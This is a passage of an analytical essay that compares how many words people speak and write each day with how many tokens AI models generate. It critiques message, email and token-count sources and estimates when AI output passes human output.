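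Newer figures don't settle this. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said WhatsApp had peaked at 30 million messages per second during the World Cup final. At that rate, a full day's total would be 2.6 trillion messages, but the peak came when much of the world was reacting to the same match. It is nearly 20 times the average rate in 2023 for all of Meta's apps combined. veb.it's *WhatsApp, quanti messaggi si inviano ogni giorno* (2026) traces the last official daily figure for WhatsApp to October 2020 and describes the figures of 140 to 150 billion now quoted as industry estimates. The 140 billion figure may be Meta's total for all its apps, misattributed to WhatsApp.

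Many messages contain no typed words. Kunal Shah, the head of WhatsApp, mentions voice notes and stickers alongside words in IANS's *WhatsApp's big plan* (2026). A sticker should count as zero words, and a voice note should count as speech.

The average length comes from *WhatsApp usage patterns and prediction of demographic characteristics*, by Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues, which analysed more than 6 million messages from just over 100 users. Another WhatsApp study, described by the University of St.Gallen, used more than 300,000 messages from 226 German volunteers. Neither sample can be used to estimate the length of a typical message in India or Brazil, let alone on WeChat. Measuring typing the way the wearable recorder measures speech would require logging everything a broad range of people write, on every app and device.

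Email counts are less precise than they look. Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) gives the number sent and received as 361.6 billion a day in 2024, 376.4 billion in 2025 and 392.5 billion in 2026. The group's *Email Statistics Report, 2023-2027* (2023) gives the same numbers for those years. A measurement of 2024 is unlikely to have matched the earlier forecast to the last decimal, so the series is probably an unrevised projection.

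The share of spam matters more than the growth. Web-hosting company Hostinger's *How many emails are sent per day?* counts more than 160 billion of 2026's daily emails, or about 41 percent, as spam. If Educating Silicon's estimate used that share instead of 85 percent and kept its other assumptions, email would come to 2.9 trillion words a day. This is probably too high, because it includes receipts, password resets and newsletters, which are neither spam nor personal writing.

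Educating Silicon's estimate of 11 billion original emails a day may also be too low. Clean Email, which sells inbox software, cites another vendor's figures of 121 emails received and 40 sent per office worker per day. At 40 each, 275 million workers would write all 11 billion, leaving none for the billions of other people who use email, though the vendor's 40 may be inflated. Even with the highest figures here, 2.9 trillion words of email and 1.2 trillion of messages, typed private text is only about 4 percent of speech.

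### Text that a model drafted

Counts of items have always included some text that no person wrote for the occasion. Educating Silicon deducts a quarter of tweets as bot-written. Language models make it harder to correct for such text because their messages look like anyone else's and tend to be longer. On the same July 2026 call, Zuckerberg said that more than 1 million businesses were using Meta's AI agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. If each business's agent sends 1,000 messages a day of 50 words each, which is a guess, the daily total would be 1 billion messages, under 1 percent of Meta's 2023 volume. Those messages would contain 50 billion words, about 8 percent of the estimated total for all messages.

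Text that a person asks a language model to write and then sends is harder to classify. Someone might type a ten-word instruction and send the resulting 150-word email unchanged. A count based on emails would include all 150 words as human writing, while a log of keystrokes would show ten. If a fifth of original emails were written this way and the rest still averaged 50 words, the apparent amount of human writing per email would rise by 40 percent, from 50 words to 70, while the amount people typed would fall to 42.

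Villalobos and colleagues exclude AI-generated text from their model of what internet users produce, but post and message counts don't separate it out. Their estimates mostly avoid this problem because the text lengths they use predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. The WhatsApp study dates from 2018 and the tweet lengths from 2020. For counting human words, these old averages may be better than new ones, unless the new ones come from studies that record what people type themselves.

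## Worldwide totals set against the output of AI

People estimated the total of human speech well before language models existed. According to one popular claim, five exabytes (5 billion gigabytes) would hold every word ever spoken. The source usually cited is *How Much Information? 2003* (Lyman and Varian, 2003), a study at the University of California, Berkeley, of how much new information people create each year. A word of English text takes up about six bytes, including the space, so five exabytes hold roughly 830 quadrillion words. At 12,800 words a day each, people have said nearly that much since the study came out in October 2003, so the claim is wrong even for plain text, because five exabytes could not also hold everything said before then.

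Mark Liberman recalculated the five-exabyte estimate for all human speech as audio, pointing out that most human languages have had no written form. His result, quoted in Boing Boing's *How many bytes to store all human speech, ever?* (2004), was about 8,000 times as large. Uncompressed speech of modest quality needs around 13,000 bytes a word, so storing audio instead of text accounts for a factor of about 2,000. Recent comparisons with AI depend just as heavily on what is counted.

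### How much humanity is supposed to produce

In February 2024, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that his company generated about 100 billion words a day and all people on Earth about 100 trillion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI generating 100 billion words per day, says CEO Sam Altman*. For 8 billion people, that is 12,500 words each a day. This is close to the amount of speech alone measured with the wearable recorders, so Altman's figure for humanity is in effect a speech figure.

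Altman returned to the comparison in December 2025, in the interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025). This time he assumed that each person produces 20,000 tokens a day, or 15,000 to 16,000 words, though he said his numbers were probably "totally wrong". At that rate, humanity produces 160 trillion tokens a day. He put one AI company's output at something like 10 trillion a day, a sixteenth of the human total. In his earlier post, the ratio was one to a thousand. He expected a single company's models to produce more than humanity, then 10 times as much, and then 100 times as much.

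The AI commentator Alan D. Thompson (2026; not the Clive Thompson who estimated email and posts in 2013) has made a more detailed comparison. He takes 13,000 spoken words per person a day from the newer recorder study and adds 3,000 for typing and other writing. At 1.33 tokens per word and 8.3 billion people, this comes to about 176 trillion tokens a day. An earlier version, *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026), used a round 20,000 words and 8 billion people and got 213 trillion.

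The figure of 3,000 written words a day has no source. Alan Thompson says it brings the total "back to" the 16,000 of the older speech study, which may be why he chose it. Counts of messages and emails support only 135 to 250 words per person. At 40 words a minute, everyone on Earth would have to type for an hour and a quarter every day to produce 3,000 words.

Replacing Alan Thompson's figure of 3,000 written words per person per day with 200 lowers the combined total only from 176 to about 144 trillion tokens a day, because people speak so much more than they write. The effect on the total for writing alone is much larger. Thompson's figure implies 33 trillion written tokens a day, while the message and email counts give 1.5 to 2.8 trillion.

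### Tokens processed and tokens generated

A bigger problem with the AI figures is that companies usually publish the number of tokens processed. This adds the tokens a model reads (the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far) to those it writes in reply, and only the written ones are comparable with what people say and write. Rosalsky (2026) explains in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* that companies use tokens to track usage and bill customers, and reading costs money too. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's total mainly shows how fast its demand for computing is growing.

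Adding the tokens read to the tokens written is especially misleading for agents, which work through a task in many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, writes 1,000 tokens in each and, before each step, rereads everything it has written so far. It writes 50,000 tokens but reads 1.2 million, because it rereads nearly all of its text several times. A count of tokens processed would include about 25 times as much reading as writing, though only the 50,000 written tokens are new text.

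When a company publishes only its total token count, Alan Thompson assumes three input tokens for each output token. He calls this ratio typical of chat, but his only worked example compares the roughly 300 trillion tokens a month that OpenAI generated with the 1.3 quadrillion that Google processed. The resulting split of 77 to 23 mixes figures from two companies, so it isn't the ratio at either one.

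Better evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that models read about 6,000 tokens and write about 800 in an average request, a ratio of 7.5:1. The average coding-agent request is about 25,000 tokens long. Epoch AI's own calculations use rounded ratios of 8:1 for the average request and 25:1 for coding agents. But OpenRouter's customers are developers, and people using a chatbot or a search engine may well send shorter requests.

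The ratio makes a large difference to the published totals:

| Total | Processed, trillion tokens a day | Generated at 3:1 | Generated at 8:1 | Generated at 25:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | 43 | 11 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| China, March 2026 | 140 | 35 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Google, May 2026 | 107 | 27 | 12 | 4.1 |
| World, estimate cited in May 2026 | 444 | 111 | 49 | 17 |
| World, estimate of June 2026 | 1,000 | 250 | 111 | 38 |
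| World, estimate of July 2026 | 370 | 93 | 41 | 14 |

Google's two figures are its announced monthly totals, 1.3 and 3.2 quadrillion, divided by 30. China's 140 trillion also appears to be tokens processed. Hale (2026), in *Today, the token economy is emerging*, writes that the country "uses" this amount, and CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, writes of ByteDance's assistant Doubao "consuming" tokens. In June, however, Alan Thompson called the 140 trillion China's "total model output" in *The sky is massive* (2026) and cited it in support of his forecast. By his own ratio, Chinese models generated about 35 trillion, which is a fifth of his figure for humanity instead of four-fifths.

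The three world totals are much less certain. Epoch AI takes the first from the research newsletter Exponential View, which estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers. The second, 30 quadrillion a month, comes from a second-hand summary on a forum of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. It is more than twice the rate of the estimate cited a month earlier. The third comes from an investor's page, I/O Fund's *AI token demand shattering forecasts*, which also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 5.6 quadrillion a month, or 187 trillion a day. The Goldman Sachs figure is surely too low for a world total, since Google and China alone add up to 247 trillion a day.

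Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, a TechRadar article from November, puts the world's present rate at 5 billion tokens a second and forecasts 317 billion a second by 2030. The present rate is probably a six-month-old estimate from Exponential View, which Epoch AI rounds to the same 5 billion, rather than a new measurement of output. That estimate counts tokens processed. Five billion a second is 432 trillion a day, and if models wrote all of those tokens, they would be producing two and a half to three times as much language as people do.

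Counting everything a model reads would be fair if the human total also included everything people hear and read. Somebody hears nearly every spoken word, so people on average hear at least as many words of conversation as they speak. Two hours of television a day, at 5,500 words an hour, would add 11,000 words. With 13,000 words produced, 13,000 heard in conversation and 11,000 from television, humanity would process about 410 trillion tokens a day, before any reading. The two hours are a guess, but on this basis the human total would roughly equal the 432 trillion.

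### Reasoning that nobody sees

Generated tokens are also an imperfect measure because many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users see little or none of it. According to Alan Thompson, reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query. He counts this reasoning as output but leaves human thinking out of the human total of 176 trillion, so the comparison treats the two sides differently. One could defend counting the reasoning because the model does write it down, as a person writes notes. But a measure of how much language reaches readers should exclude the hidden text.

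Copies make AI output hard to count, as they do with email. Google's AI-generated search summaries reach more than 2 billion people, and Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* suggests that thousands of users may see the same one. Google's totals don't show whether it counts such a summary once or every time someone sees it.

### How much each choice moves the date

Alan Thompson projected in February 2026 that all AI models together would pass human speech and writing by June, and that a single company would do so by January 2027. He put worldwide AI output at about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and assumed it would grow tenfold each year. At that rate, it would reach the human total of 176 trillion tokens a day in the middle of June. ByteDance, the largest producer on his list at 15.75 trillion, would reach that total on its own in the middle of January.

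If AI output grows tenfold a year, an error of a factor of ten in either total moves the date when AI output passes human output by one year. The table applies this rule to the main choices.

| Choice | Factor | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and writing, instead of the message and email counts alone | 50–95 | 20–24 months later |
| Leaving out hidden reasoning, if it is nine-tenths of output | 10 | 12 months later |
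| 25 tokens read per token written, instead of three | 6.5 | 10 months later |
| Tokens processed, instead of generated at 3:1 | 4 | 7 months earlier |
| Highest instead of lowest assumption about world speech | 2.4 | 5 months later |
| 200 written words a person, instead of 3,000, in the combined total | 1.2 | 1 month earlier |

As with Epoch's exhaustion date, uncertainty about how much people speak has little effect on the estimated date when AI's output passes humanity's. A few companies could remove most of the uncertainty about that date by publishing separate totals for tokens read, hidden reasoning and visible answers.

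Growth may also be slower than tenfold, which would make every shift in the table longer. Epoch AI reports growth of around ten times a year both for Google and for all providers. Google's monthly total rose 330-fold in the two years to May 2026, according to I/O Fund, but only sevenfold in the second year. It rose from the 1.3 quadrillion tokens announced in October 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May, an annual rate of between four- and fivefold. OpenRouter has grown much faster, with weekly volume reaching 137 trillion tokens in early September, 20 times the level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). That is only about 20 trillion a day, and some of the growth must come from customers who switched from elsewhere.

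### Which crossings have happened

AI now produces more text than people write. Altman's December 2025 figure of 10 trillion tokens a day for one company is several times the 1.5 to 2.8 trillion that people type in messages and emails. Those counts leave out office documents, schoolwork and handwriting, but even if including these tripled the total, it would be at most 8.4 trillion. Google's October 2025 volume gives a similar result, with 4.8 trillion tokens generated a day if there were eight input tokens for each output token.

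The investment firm ARK Invest also says that AI passed human written output in 2025. The year doesn't depend much on which estimate of human writing is used. Alan Thompson's very high estimate of 33 trillion written tokens a day, compared with his own figures for AI, puts the crossing around the end of September 2025. Lower estimates put it earlier, perhaps in late 2024. If hidden reasoning made up nine-tenths of AI output, visible AI text would have passed the lower estimates about a year later, and Thompson's only in the second half of 2026.

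It seems more likely than not that AI models overtook human speech and writing combined in 2026, if hidden reasoning counts, but the evidence does not establish this. Only one entry in the table of token volumes exceeds the human total of 144 trillion tokens a day, and it combines the least reliable world total with the lowest ratio. The June and July estimates are also several months old. If volumes have since grown five to ten times a year, models in early December generate roughly 170 to 740 trillion tokens a day at a ratio of 3:1, 80 to 330 trillion at 8:1 and 25 to 115 trillion at 25:1. The first range is entirely above 144 trillion, the second includes it and the third is entirely below.

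AI chips could generate more text than people do, provided requests are not too long. People speak and write about 1.7 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI calculates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could have generated 20 billion a second if every request were 8,000 tokens long. The rate falls to 6 billion with requests of 25,000 tokens, and to 500 million, less than a third of the human rate, with requests of 128,000. These are estimates of the chips' capacity when running one open model, Kimi K2.6, not of their actual output.

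For some people, the output of the AI they use passed their own speech and writing long ago. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Counting one generated token for every 25 used, Epoch AI converts this to about 1 million generated tokens per employee per day, compared with the around 17,000 that an average person speaks and writes.

In May 2026, Google's models were generating fewer tokens a day than humanity's 144 trillion, since Google processed only 107 trillion a day, including input. If that volume grows fivefold a year, the tokens its models generate would reach 144 trillion a day in mid-2027 if the ratio of input to output tokens is 3:1, and around the end of 2027 if it is 8:1.
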